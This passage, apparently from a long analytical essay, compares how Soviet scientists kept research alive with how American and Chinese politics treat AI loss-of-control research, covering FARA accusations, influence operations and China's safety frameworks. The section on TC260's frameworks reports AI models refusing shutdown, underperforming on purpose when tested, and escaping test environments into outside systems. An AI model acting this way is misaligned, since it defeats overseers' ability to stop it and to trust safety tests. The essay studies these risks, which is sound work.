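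Soviet modellers also had an institute in Moscow, VNIISI, which forecast how countries would develop over the next twenty or thirty years. Dzhermen Gvishiani, a senior science official, strongly supported global modelling, but the state planning committee would not give the modellers usable figures on the Soviet economy. They turned to personal contacts abroad, and IIASA supplied data on world markets. Some told Rindzevičiūtė that they could easily get CIA reports on the Soviet economy, but not data from their own government's statisticians.

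In 1979, 1982 and 1984 the modellers reported to the prime minister that Soviet growth would fall sharply unless the government spent much more on research and development. Their final report showed growth falling from 4.5% in 1980 to 2.1% in 2000. Rindzevičiūtė thinks they probably chose this curve with care. They presented it alongside a curve that showed American growth slowing even more, and they never modelled a Soviet collapse because they were afraid to. When they published some of the results in 1985, the censors removed most of the information about the Soviet Union.

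The same censors, as Rindzevičiūtė points out, accepted studies in which a nuclear winter killed every Soviet citizen. The nuclear winter studies and the growth projections both came from Soviet scientists with computers, foreign contacts and a patron. But Moscow could blame NATO for a nuclear winter, while it could blame only its own planners for slow growth. The growth modellers evidently knew this, since they made the American curve look worse.

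The forecast fits the pattern in the table, since a patron got an unwelcome result to the prime minister but could not get it past the censors. Comparing it with the nuclear winter studies does not isolate the effect of shared danger, because the cases also differed in other ways. The nuclear winter studies were useful abroad and relied on published American assumptions, while the forecast was embarrassing and nobody could properly check it without state secrets.

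### How much ten cases can show

The trouble with the forecast affects the whole comparison. Seven yes-or-no conditions allow

2^7 = 128

combinations. Ten cases can fill at most ten of them, which leaves at least 118 that nobody has observed. There is no American case in which the government suppressed a whole field, for example, and no Soviet case of research that survived openly without a patron. If all the failures come from one country, it is impossible to separate the effects of the conditions from the effects of living there.

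The table is also not fully settled. Eleven entries are disputed, and there are 2^11 = 2,048 ways to mark them yes or no. A historian who read the sources differently could change other entries too. For instance, they might argue that nuclear winter was never separate from Soviet doctrine, since it contradicted the civil defence manuals.

Chance alone could produce some of the patterns. Suppose that none of the seven conditions mattered, and that each was as likely to be absent as present in every case. A given condition would be absent from all three failures with a probability of 1/8. The chance that at least one of the seven would be absent from all three is

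1 − (7/8)^7 ≈ 0.61.

In the table, shared danger and separation are both absent from every failure. If none of the conditions mattered, two or more would still be absent from every failure by chance about 21% of the time.

This calculation treats the cases and conditions as independent, which they are not. Velikhov was patron to both nuclear winter research and the seismic project, so two of the best examples of patronage depend on one unusually able man. Two rows come from Pugwash, and many of the physicists knew one another. Historians also find it easier to study research that took place than research that scientists were too frightened to propose. If fear prevented many Soviet projects from starting, the count of three failures greatly understates how hard it was to work without permission.

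A better design would compare many subjects within one country. According to *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista planned his research on Soviet security policy partly in this way, comparing issues where foreign activists were present with issues where they were absent, and including cases where Soviet policy did not become more moderate. Nobody seems to have done the same for the survival of research, which would require a list of proposals that Soviet institutes rejected.

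Repeatability has the best support of the seven conditions, mainly because there is a clear reason why it should work. If several groups can obtain a result, silencing one does not remove it. The case for having a patron in a closed state is also good, since the files show scientists asking for permission. The support for shared danger is weaker, and the evidence for a counterpart is little more than the fact that one was always present.

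### What scientists' influence depended on

Most scholars who have studied these scientists wanted to explain their influence on policy, and their theories are less good at explaining how the research survived. Adler studies what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of experts with a recognised claim to knowledge who share values, ideas about cause and effect, and a policy they want to promote. Such experts matter most when leaders are uncertain. Haas (1992) argues in *Epistemic communities and international policy coordination* that they can help a government decide what its interests are.

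Adler applies this to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. In his account, American strategists and scientists worked out the theory of arms control among themselves in the late 1950s. The American government then selected their ideas as a basis for negotiation, and the ideas spread to Moscow. The experts belonged to several factions that disagreed on some points but shared enough ground to oppose their rivals. On this view, the group that mattered was American, and it needed its own government's backing before it could have much effect on Moscow.

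Adler treats ideas as only part of the explanation for the treaty. He lists other Soviet reasons, including fear of the American lead in technology, the arrival of missiles with several warheads, a wish to secure equality with the United States, and hopes of saving money for the civilian economy. Any of these might have led Moscow to negotiate.

Domestic institutions explain why the same experts could succeed in one capital and fail in another. *Ideas do not float freely* (Risse, 1994) argues that they needed a way into the political system and then allies strong enough to win. The United States had many ways in, through Congress, the press and rival departments, but an alliance that won one vote could lose the next, as supporters of a test moratorium found in 1986. In Moscow almost everything depended on reaching the top leadership, but a leader who listened could change policy quickly.

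The history of "common security" supports this. The idea was that neither side can be safe unless both feel safe. West German Social Democrats brought it into an international commission that was led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme and included the Soviet foreign policy adviser Georgi Arbatov. The commission reported in 1982, and Gorbachev was using very similar language by February 1986. Risse estimates that the idea took less than four years to affect policy in Moscow and about ten in West Germany. It never became more than a minority view in Washington.

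Evangelista found the most direct evidence that influence can fall as freedom grows. *The paradox of state strength* reports that Soviet and then Russian institutions became more open after 1989. Foreign and Russian disarmament campaigners faced fewer restrictions on what they could promote, but they also became less effective. They no longer needed permission, yet they could no longer change policy by persuading a few people at the top. If research survived because it influenced policy, these scientists should have been in danger just as they became freer.

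The historian Paul Rubinson faults scientists for helping to preserve nuclear deterrence and examines what they gave up for influence. In his account, the American government came to treat legitimate science as a technical service to national security and dismissed moral objections to the bomb as emotional. Many scientists responded by keeping to technical arguments, so they kept their access but could no longer say in public that some weapons were wrong.

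Rubinson's argument qualifies the good American record in the table, because research can remain legal and well funded while researchers learn which conclusions will get them ignored. But fallout and nuclear winter are difficult cases for a strong version of his view, because research on both gave the government's critics technical arguments that officials had to answer. The pressure he describes probably affected how advisers spoke more than whether researchers did the calculations.

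### Détente and new leaders

Perhaps none of the seven conditions mattered much, and research prospered when relations improved or a tolerant leader took power. The timing often fits this explanation. Kraft and colleagues regard the thaw after Stalin's death in 1953 as the most important political change that made Pugwash possible. New leaders were in power when Parin and Sakharov regained their freedom and when the American seismologists reached Kazakhstan.

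Leadership is an even more likely explanation for the scientists' influence. According to Risse, exchanges between Western arms control experts and Soviet institutes had almost no effect on Soviet policy before Gorbachev. The scientists were much the same people before and after 1985, but Gorbachev took office that year with few firm ideas about foreign policy and wanted expert advice from outside the military.

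Economic decline may have mattered more than the scientists or the leader's open mind. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complain that scholars have built dozens of elaborate models of how ideas changed Soviet policy, but only a few simple accounts of the country's material difficulties. A government short of money had its own reasons to welcome an argument for fewer weapons. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista makes the more modest claim that foreign scientists and activists were crucial "at times", because they supplied a closed society with information and ideas. His claim is compatible with an economic explanation, since economic pressure can make a leader look for a new policy without determining which one he chooses.

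Détente and leadership are weaker explanations of why research survived. Soviet scientists spoke publicly about nuclear winter in 1983, when US-Soviet relations were at their worst in twenty years. Détente did help them, because they got time on American computers through agreements made in 1972 that had outlasted it. IIASA also opened in 1972 and remained a meeting place into the late 1980s. But détente did not protect biologists who might have wanted to discuss the Soviet weapons programme, which grew rapidly while détente lasted.

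New leaders opened only some subjects to research. Genetics stayed under Lysenko's control for most of Khrushchev's thaw. Gorbachev let foreigners put seismometers near a nuclear test site in 1986, but Soviet doctors were still blaming the Sverdlovsk anthrax deaths on tainted meat in 1988. The leader and the general state of relations were the same in both cases. The difference was that the seismometers could show that the Soviet Union was keeping its word, while an honest investigation of the deaths would have shown that it was not.

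A change of leader and the support of a patron are also hard to treat as rival explanations, because a patron's influence depends on his standing with the people in charge. Velikhov accompanied Gorbachev to London in 1984, the year before Gorbachev took power. He could promise the Americans access to Kazakhstan before he had permission because he had good reason to think he could get it.

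## How is loss-of-control research cast as helping China in the United States?

American scientists who study loss of control test whether AI systems hide what they are doing, pursue goals that nobody gave them or resist shutdown, and look for ways to prevent these behaviors. Unlike Aleksandrov, they do not need the government's permission to publish. But since 2024 American politicians have repeatedly asked whether people who warn about AI are serving a foreign state.

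The accusers often merge three activities. Some people oppose data centres, the large computing sites on which AI runs, usually because of electricity prices or strain on local resources. Others campaign for a pause or slowdown in AI development, and a third group does technical research on loss of control. A farmer can object to a data centre without believing that AI will ever escape human control, and an engineer can study loss of control at a company that is rapidly building data centres. Evidence that China encourages opposition to data centres is therefore only weak evidence that it encourages loss-of-control research.

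### A British centre in San Francisco

The first request for an investigation had little to do with China. On 21 November 2024 Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit. Cruz argued that GovAI should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). GovAI had commented on federal policy, spoken at a Senate forum and lobbied in Washington, and that week it was co-hosting a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute.

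The foreign powers in this letter were Britain and the European Union. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), accused Europeans of "seeking to hamstring US AI development". China appeared only as the country that would gain if American companies had to follow European rules.

Cruz wrote that people who worried about AI safety meant disinformation, bias and the environment, and that GovAI seemed to focus on "left-wing social policy". He did not mention loss of control, though the people he named work close to that subject. The conference was about frontier AI safety frameworks, the rules by which companies decide what to do when a model becomes dangerous, and loss of control is one of the dangers that such rules address.

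His legal argument had a gap, because FARA requires agents to register, not the foreign principals they act for. The letter called GovAI a principal, which a British organisation can be, but then concluded that GovAI should register. It also cited research collaborations with the British institute, but collaborating with a government is different from taking orders from it.

A footnote in the letter matters more to scientists. FARA exempts scholarly and scientific work, but Cruz argued that this covers only people who do nothing else. He cited 2023 Justice Department advice that any political activity would end the exemption. On this reading, a scientist acting for a foreign institute could publish on loss of control without registering, but might have to register after telling a federal agency what the results imply for policy.

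### Three letters about data centres

By June 2026 the accusation had moved to China and data centres. On 4 June Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and two colleagues wrote to the FBI director and to David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who lead the president's council of science advisers. According to Gizmodo, the three letter writers asked for a briefing within two weeks on foreign campaigns "targeting artificial intelligence development in the U.S." Their complaint was narrower than that phrase, which could cover any critic of AI. They claimed "strong evidence" that campaigns linked to China were partly responsible for local opposition to data centres, according to E&E News' *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*.

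Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department for a full investigation on 10 June. His letter (Senator Cotton's office, 2026) focuses on Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai who funds left-wing non-profits. Cotton conceded that Americans had valid concerns about energy costs and natural resources. In one passage he went beyond data centres and complained that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted a panel on "the existential threat of AI" at which two of the four speakers were "Chinese government affiliates".

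One of the two was a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which also hosts defence laboratories. China's leading universities belong to the state, so nearly any prominent Chinese scientist would count as a government affiliate by this standard. The professor's employer is a reason to ask whether the Chinese government approved the visit, but it does not show that the government chose what the professor said, let alone that it directed the Americans on the panel.

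On 21 July six House Republicans sent the department a third letter, published by Representative Gooden's office (2026). They asked whether groups that lobby or advocate on "AI infrastructure or export controls" should register under FARA. The export controls are American limits on selling advanced chips to China.

Cotton and the six House members relied on the same report, published in May by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, so their letters add no independent evidence to it. According to the Washington Free Beacon, the report's main finding is that groups funded by Singham had for five years published papers against chip controls and articles describing American data centres as part of a new cold war on China.

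Plenty of opposition to data centres can also be explained without China. *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home* (Davidson and Portuondo, 2026) describes local officials resisting them in Guthrie's strongly Republican district. According to a TechRadar headline, Republicans lead 55% of the opposition.

### The accusation reaches the slowdown campaign

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave those who say loss-of-control research helps China a new proposal to criticize. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on the risks could keep up. He listed loss of control among those risks, along with cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. He did not propose a halt, and he warned that failing to build the technology could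 leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

Critics replied within days that the plan would help Beijing, as in Leavy's (2026) *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI, pointed out that China had no "doomer groups" pressing for a pause. According to Siegel, Sacks treated this as a primary sign that the American campaign was manufactured. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called a former Anthropic employee's widely read resignation post a psy-op (psychological operation).

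President Trump then attacked the targets together. *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents* (Klippenstein, 2026) quotes four of his posts. In one, he called people who say that AI will destroy the world and that data centres are bad for a neighbourhood "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". In another, he attributed the whole outburst to America's lead over other countries. Days later, he wrote that the government would use the existing criminal and civil justice system to look for bad actors.

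| Accuser | Target | Alleged foreign role |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz, November 2024 | A British AI governance centre and its conference on safety frameworks | Britain and the EU promote regulation, and China gains |
| Guthrie and colleagues, June 2026 | Opposition to data centres | China and other adversaries run influence campaigns |
| Cotton, June 2026 | Opposition to data centres, and one panel on AI's "existential threat" | China pays for a network of non-profits |
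| Gooden and colleagues, July 2026 | Advocacy on AI infrastructure and export controls | China works through money and state media |
| Sacks, September 2026 | Campaigns for a pause | The lack of Chinese counterparts suggests a manufactured campaign |
| Trump, September 2026 | Opposition to data centres, and people who say AI will destroy the world | Only China is happy about it |

None of the six singles out technical research on loss of control. Trump's phrase comes closest, because some of the scientists who do this research also say publicly that AI could destroy the world. But the posts condemn people for saying so and don't name any experiment or laboratory.

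### The Justice Department's warning

On 16 September, two days after Trump's posts about a conspiracy, the Justice Department issued a press release on unregistered foreign agents. The law firm Wiley Rein explained it the same day in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026). The department referred to FARA and Section 951. FARA is mainly about disclosure and covers people who act for foreign governments, companies or individuals. Section 951 makes it a crime to act for a foreign government without notifying the attorney general, and prosecutors generally use it in cases that resemble spying.

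Klippenstein took the press release as a threat to critics of AI, largely because of its timing, though he noted that it identified no specific protests. Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026) took it as a threat to people protesting against the war on Iran and the blockade of Cuba. The legal podcast on which Aaron and Hickey discussed it, in *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?* (2026), called the announcement "unusual". The timing fits both readings, and a warning this vague can discourage several groups, whichever its drafters had in mind.

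Both duties apply only to people acting as someone's agent, so a researcher whom nobody abroad has asked, directed or paid does not have to register. Klippenstein also wrote that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in public must now notify the government, which overstates the law.

FARA enforcement has also both loosened and tightened. Holtzman Vogel's *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement* reports that in February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal FARA investigations to espionage-like conduct. That September, a presidential memorandum on domestic political violence ordered officials to investigate and prosecute possible FARA violations. In May 2026, a court convicted former congressman David Rivera over a secret lobbying campaign for a foreign client, which is very different from publishing a paper about AI.

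### What OpenAI found

The most detailed public evidence of Chinese activity is OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which appeared on the day of Cotton's letter. It describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that OpenAI had banned. It does not give the number of accounts.

OpenAI called the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They wrote their prompts in Chinese, posed as Americans, and asked for short comments and comic strips about data centres driving up household electricity bills. Fake accounts on X posted the results with links to real news stories about power prices. The operators also tried to harass Chinese dissidents.

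The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons and comments that accused the United States of seeking technological dominance. Its operators asked for pictures of Trump but none of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. One operator described the accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. Other fake accounts, probably part of the same network, spread false stories that ChatGPT had exposed its users' data.

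Most of the posts drew little or no visible response. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far an influence operation spreads, because it stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond its own network. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) likewise reported that the campaigns did not seem to have worked.

OpenAI had a motive to make the threat look large, because it depends on data centres and one of the operations attacked it directly. Its admission that the campaigns failed is therefore more believable than its warnings about what they might lead to.

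The report contains nothing about loss of control. The operators chose electricity bills and tariffs, which already angered many Americans. This is weak evidence that loss of control was not a Chinese propaganda theme, since OpenAI can see only what people do with its own products. OpenAI notes that Chinese influence operators also run models on their own machines.

### Five versions of the charge, applied to AI

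The American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960, when China had no AI programme to protect, that people might set machines to work and then be unable to interfere in time. The claim that China invented the fear of losing control of AI would therefore be very hard to defend, and the letters do not make it. Even the operators whom OpenAI caught borrowed their complaints about electricity from American newspapers.

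Chinese direction is a more serious possibility for some of the groups that oppose data centres. Cotton wrote that investigations had found the Chinese government to be the "ultimate paymaster" of Singham's network, though he noted that nobody in it had faced a FARA charge. The six House members cite a late June Fox News report that the Justice Department had opened a grand jury investigation into Singham's funding. Bank records would be much better evidence than anything in the letters. But even if they proved Cotton right, they would concern groups that campaign against data centres and chip controls, not laboratories that test AI models.

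Cotton's largest figure also does not measure Chinese funding. He wrote that foreign-funded charities tied to the campaign had reportedly put more than $2 billion into American advocacy groups, a "significant portion" of it into groups opposing data centres. He did not say how large that portion was or how much of the money was Chinese, and a charity with a Swiss donor would also count as foreign-funded.

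A group's position on export controls is a more useful sign of whether it serves Beijing. A group that Beijing directed would have good reason to oppose controls on chips, as the Singham groups do. Amodei has argued for stricter controls since at least January 2025. An agent might occasionally disguise himself by taking a position that harmed his employer, but stricter controls would deprive China of the chips it most needs.

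The claim that China amplifies American disputes is well supported for data centres. Besides OpenAI's findings, The Statesman's *How China-linked operators used ChatGPT to stir America's tech debates* quotes John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, as saying that Chinese state media had published articles in English meant to divide Americans over data centres. The evidence suggests that China is not amplifying calls for a slowdown, because its foreign ministry responded to Amodei's concerns by warning against "fearmongering", which a government promoting his proposal would be unlikely to do.

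These accusations have almost nothing to do with leaks. Cotton's remark about Tsinghua's defence laboratories hints at leaks, but he did not allege that anyone on Sanders's panel had disclosed a secret.

Sacks's argument needs separate treatment because it relies on an absence. Suppose the chance that China created the American pause campaign is 2% before anyone considers Chinese campaigners. If China had created it, Beijing would almost certainly not tolerate a similar campaign at home, so the chance of finding no such groups there might be 99%. But the Communist Party restricts independent campaigns in any case, so the chance of finding none might be 95% even if the American campaign is entirely genuine. Bayes' rule then gives

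(0.02 × 0.99) / (0.02 × 0.99 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 2.1%.

The absence of Chinese groups is almost no evidence of who started the American ones. In 1982 the Soviet police cut off the telephones of Moscow's independent peace group, but that was no reason to think the Soviet government had founded the nuclear freeze campaign in America.

The accusers have interests of their own. TechNet, an association of technology companies, welcomed the House request for an investigation and said that adversaries would go to great lengths to compromise American innovation. Its members may sincerely believe this. But if money from an interested party makes arguments against data centres suspect, the same should apply to arguments for them, though the money doesn't settle whether either side is right.

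### If only America slows down

Sacks also argues that if nobody in China can press for a pause, American campaigners can slow only their own country. This is a better argument than the one about manufactured campaigns.

A simple model shows its force. Suppose that American AI is L months ahead and that both countries would otherwise advance at the same speed. America then slows to a fraction r of its former speed, and China does not. China catches up after t months, when

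L + rt = t, so t = L / (1 − r).

If America has a six-month lead and slows to half speed, China catches up in 12 months. America makes six months' progress in that time, so it gains six months of delay to work on safety. If it slows only to three-quarters speed, China takes 24 months to catch up, but America makes 18 months' progress and again gains six months of delay. A gentler slowdown keeps America ahead for longer, but the total delay before China catches up cannot exceed America's initial lead.

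The model assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. If Chinese developers learn from American models, an American slowdown would slow them as well. Suppose that China falls to three-quarters speed when America falls to half. China then needs

6 / (0.75 − 0.5) = 24 months

to catch up, and America gains 12 months of delay instead of six. How much China relies on American advances therefore matters a great deal to the argument, and people who call a slowdown a gift to China seldom estimate it.

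Supporters of a slowdown take competition with China seriously. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who works for the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risks very small would require many years of slower development, and that America's lead is far shorter than that. He concludes that the United States needs an agreement with China. He would pause American development at once to gain time and to show Beijing that the offer was serious. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

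Amodei rejects that plan. In his second essay, published on 30 November, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland objects that Amodei seems to think a domestic slowdown could be enough. They disagree largely about how long it will take to learn to control advanced AI. If a few extra months would be enough, America could use its lead to slow down without China's cooperation, but a one-sided slowdown cannot provide many years.

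Others question how much a Chinese lead would matter. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last and how it would become military domination. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. That last question is the best reply to the charge of one-sided restraint, because the charge covers the danger of coming second but omits the danger of coming first with a system that nobody controls. But the reply holds only if loss of control is likely enough to justify the delay, which is what researchers are trying to find out.

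Technical research on loss of control does not itself slow AI development, and a finding that control is easier than people feared would weaken the case for a slowdown. A government that ignored the research would have to decide how fast to develop AI without knowing the danger, whatever China was doing.

### Effects on researchers and on federal testing

It is hard to name a grant or job that a loss-of-control researcher has lost because of these accusations. The pressure is clearest on people who advise the American government and have foreign employers or funders. They have to consider whether Cruz's reading of FARA might apply to them, and a small institute can less easily afford legal advice than Anthropic can. Some may decide to publish their research but say nothing about policy. Such decisions leave no record, like the projects that Soviet scientists were afraid to propose.

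The accusations have not silenced the leading companies. Amodei returned to the subject in November, after Trump's posts, and asked for more scrutiny. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and slower development overall. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI also wants to slow the pace. Officials who call the slowdown a Chinese project now have to explain why two of the leading American companies support it.

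Rivalry with China has also given federal testing some political support. In May 2025 Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on his committee, urged the Commerce Department to expand the US AI Safety Institute. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute's Role* (2025) quotes their argument that national security required "better understanding, predicting, and preparing for the PRC's AI progress". Six months earlier, Cruz had cited GovAI's membership of the institute's consortium as one reason he suspected foreign influence.

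In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Evaluating a Chinese model takes many of the same skills as finding out whether an American one evades its controls, so funding for the first can help sustain the second. But a federal centre needs the government's permission for its research. Politicians who support the centre for its findings about China have less reason to defend it when it reports that an American model is dangerous.

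## How is loss-of-control research treated in China?

Chinese scientists can publish experiments on loss of control, including ones that show Chinese models behaving badly. The Chinese government distrusts American appeals for AI safety but shares some of the concern behind them. On 14 September 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering" when a reporter asked about Amodei's call to slow AI development. The same day, at a cybersecurity event in Jinan, a committee guided by China's internet regulator published a warning that AI was starting to improve itself, perhaps faster than people could foresee or control.

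### Objections to American safety appeals

Chinese state media had accused Anthropic of trying to hold China back well before Amodei proposed a slowdown. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) appeared in June, after the company advised Washington to take tougher measures against Chinese AI. On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, commented on American efforts to restrain "dangerous capabilities" in other countries. According to Siegel's summary, it said nobody would believe these efforts were sincere while American companies escaped real scrutiny at home.

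The state-backed Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The newspaper said the essay's true purpose was to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a Global Times article on the website of People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, quotes an expert who called Amodei's rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless".

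The newspaper was right that Amodei wanted to keep China behind, and he said so openly. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling. This does not show that he made up the danger of losing control of AI, because someone who feared both advanced AI and the Chinese government would ask for a slowdown and for export controls.

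The foreign ministry's remark is also less dismissive than "fearmongering" alone suggests. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) gives the whole sentence, in which the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Amodei had written that AI might escape control and that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" to the world. Guo may have been objecting to fear of AI or to fear of China, and his mention of confrontation makes fear of China at least as likely.

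Four days later the Global Times published a longer attack, *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). Its reporters accepted that there were "legitimate safety concerns around AI" but concluded that the American companies wanted to protect their dominance of the market. They correctly pointed out that the companies were still buying computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares. But this is weak evidence of motive, because a company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down together would also keep building until its competitors agreed.

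The Chinese commentaries object that China would have to accept limits that American companies avoid. Of the five versions of the charge, this is closest to one-sided restraint. The commentaries criticize American executives and officials, not Chinese scientists who study loss of control. A Chinese scientist who publicly supported Amodei's plan, including its chip controls, might be treated very differently.

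### What Xi means by human control

China's leader, Xi Jinping, has used almost the same words about AI before several audiences. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said that it should "always remain under human control". On 24 September he told reporters at the White House that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep it so, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) quotes China's official account of the talks that followed, according to which he repeated the point to Trump in private. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that he made it again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

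Preventing "loss of control" of AI can mean two things. Engineers use "control" to mean the ability to stop or correct an AI system. A Communist Party leader may also mean the party's authority over the companies that build AI and over what their chatbots tell people. The two meanings overlap, because an AI system that nobody could stop would also be outside the party's authority. But they are not the same, since a chatbot might obey every censorship rule and still deceive the people testing it.

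Many people in China think the state could deal with a rogue AI. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo suggests that Beijing might simply pull the plug, shut down the internet and detain those responsible. A government with that much power over its networks has options that others lack, but they would help only if officials noticed the problem in time and the system had not already copied itself to computers abroad.

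Other Chinese officials worry more about American AI. The day before the framework came out, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. An attack with a foreign tool is a different problem from a Chinese system escaping its makers' control. But both can justify spending on AI security, so researchers who study loss of control may benefit from alarm about foreign attacks.

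### Loss of control in the official frameworks

The September warning came from National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. TC260 has issued three versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework in three years. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) notes that the first version already included the possibility of AI trying to seize control from humans. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how the second developed the idea.

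| Version | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power |
| 2.0, September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first. "Preventing loss of control" becomes a principle of governance |
| 3.0, September 2026 | AI already shows a trend towards improving itself. Some models have reportedly refused to shut down, hidden their abilities or broken out of tests |

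The main change is that Chinese work on loss of control increasingly describes current models rather than a future scenario. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has a box on unexpected behaviour, which describes how some models refused shutdown, some performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, and others broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. The committee concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt AI systems and to trust safety tests.

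TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports and names no company. The break-ins resemble an incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The committee therefore seems to rely partly on what American companies have disclosed, much as Soviet nuclear winter modellers relied on American war scenarios. TC260 is in a better position than those modellers were, because Chinese laboratories can run their own tests.

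In the framework's section on supply-chain risks, TC260 also accuses "certain countries" of using export controls to maliciously block the world's supply of AI technology. But it criticizes the ways both American and Chinese companies prefer to release models. Outsiders can hardly audit the safeguards on closed models, which the leading American companies sell. Users can remove the safeguards from open models, which Chinese companies promote, and the developer cannot repair every copy. The criticism of open models suggests that the committee was interested in more than criticizing America.

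TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority", and its framework is not binding. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says that regulators may still use it as a benchmark. In May 2026, the internet regulator and other agencies issued more specific guidelines for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidelines tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. They list "operational loss of control" as a risk and say that users should keep the final decision. Unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but its standards let developers commission outside assessments.

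### Who does the research

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, founded in 2020 with government backing, is probably the most important centre for loss-of-control research in China. It builds its own AI models and also tests models for danger. Its leaders promote what they call the AI-45° law, under which capability and safety should advance together, following the 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. The rule is difficult to apply because nobody has a common unit for the two axes, but it allows a scientist to ask for more safety research without asking China to stop developing AI.

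The laboratory's staff also help to explain official policy. After the second framework came out, Wang Yingchun, a researcher there, wrote on the internet regulator's website that the aim had grown from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, which he called a "major leap". According to China Daily, he listed humanity's long-term survival among the things the framework should protect. Scientists who want to study loss of control can now cite the regulator's website to show that the subject is respectable.

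Most other groups work at universities, including Fudan in Shanghai and Tsinghua and Peking University in Beijing. The state owns these universities, so it employs the researchers and pays for much of their work. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 around the time of an international AI summit in Paris, links Tsinghua, the Shanghai laboratory and several other institutions. It is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had set up, but so far it has mainly represented Chinese experts abroad, while its members do the testing.

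Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows the field, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). If papers appear at random times, the difference of 21 has a standard error of about

√(57 + 36) ≈ 9.6.

The rise is therefore a little more than twice what chance would typically produce. It probably reflects real growth, but comparing two single months is weak evidence of a trend, and frontier safety includes subjects other than loss of control, such as misuse by criminals. Concordia, which wrote a framework for managing frontier risks with the Shanghai laboratory in 2025, also has an interest in showing that the field is active. But the papers are public, so others can check its count.

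### Experiments on copying and deception

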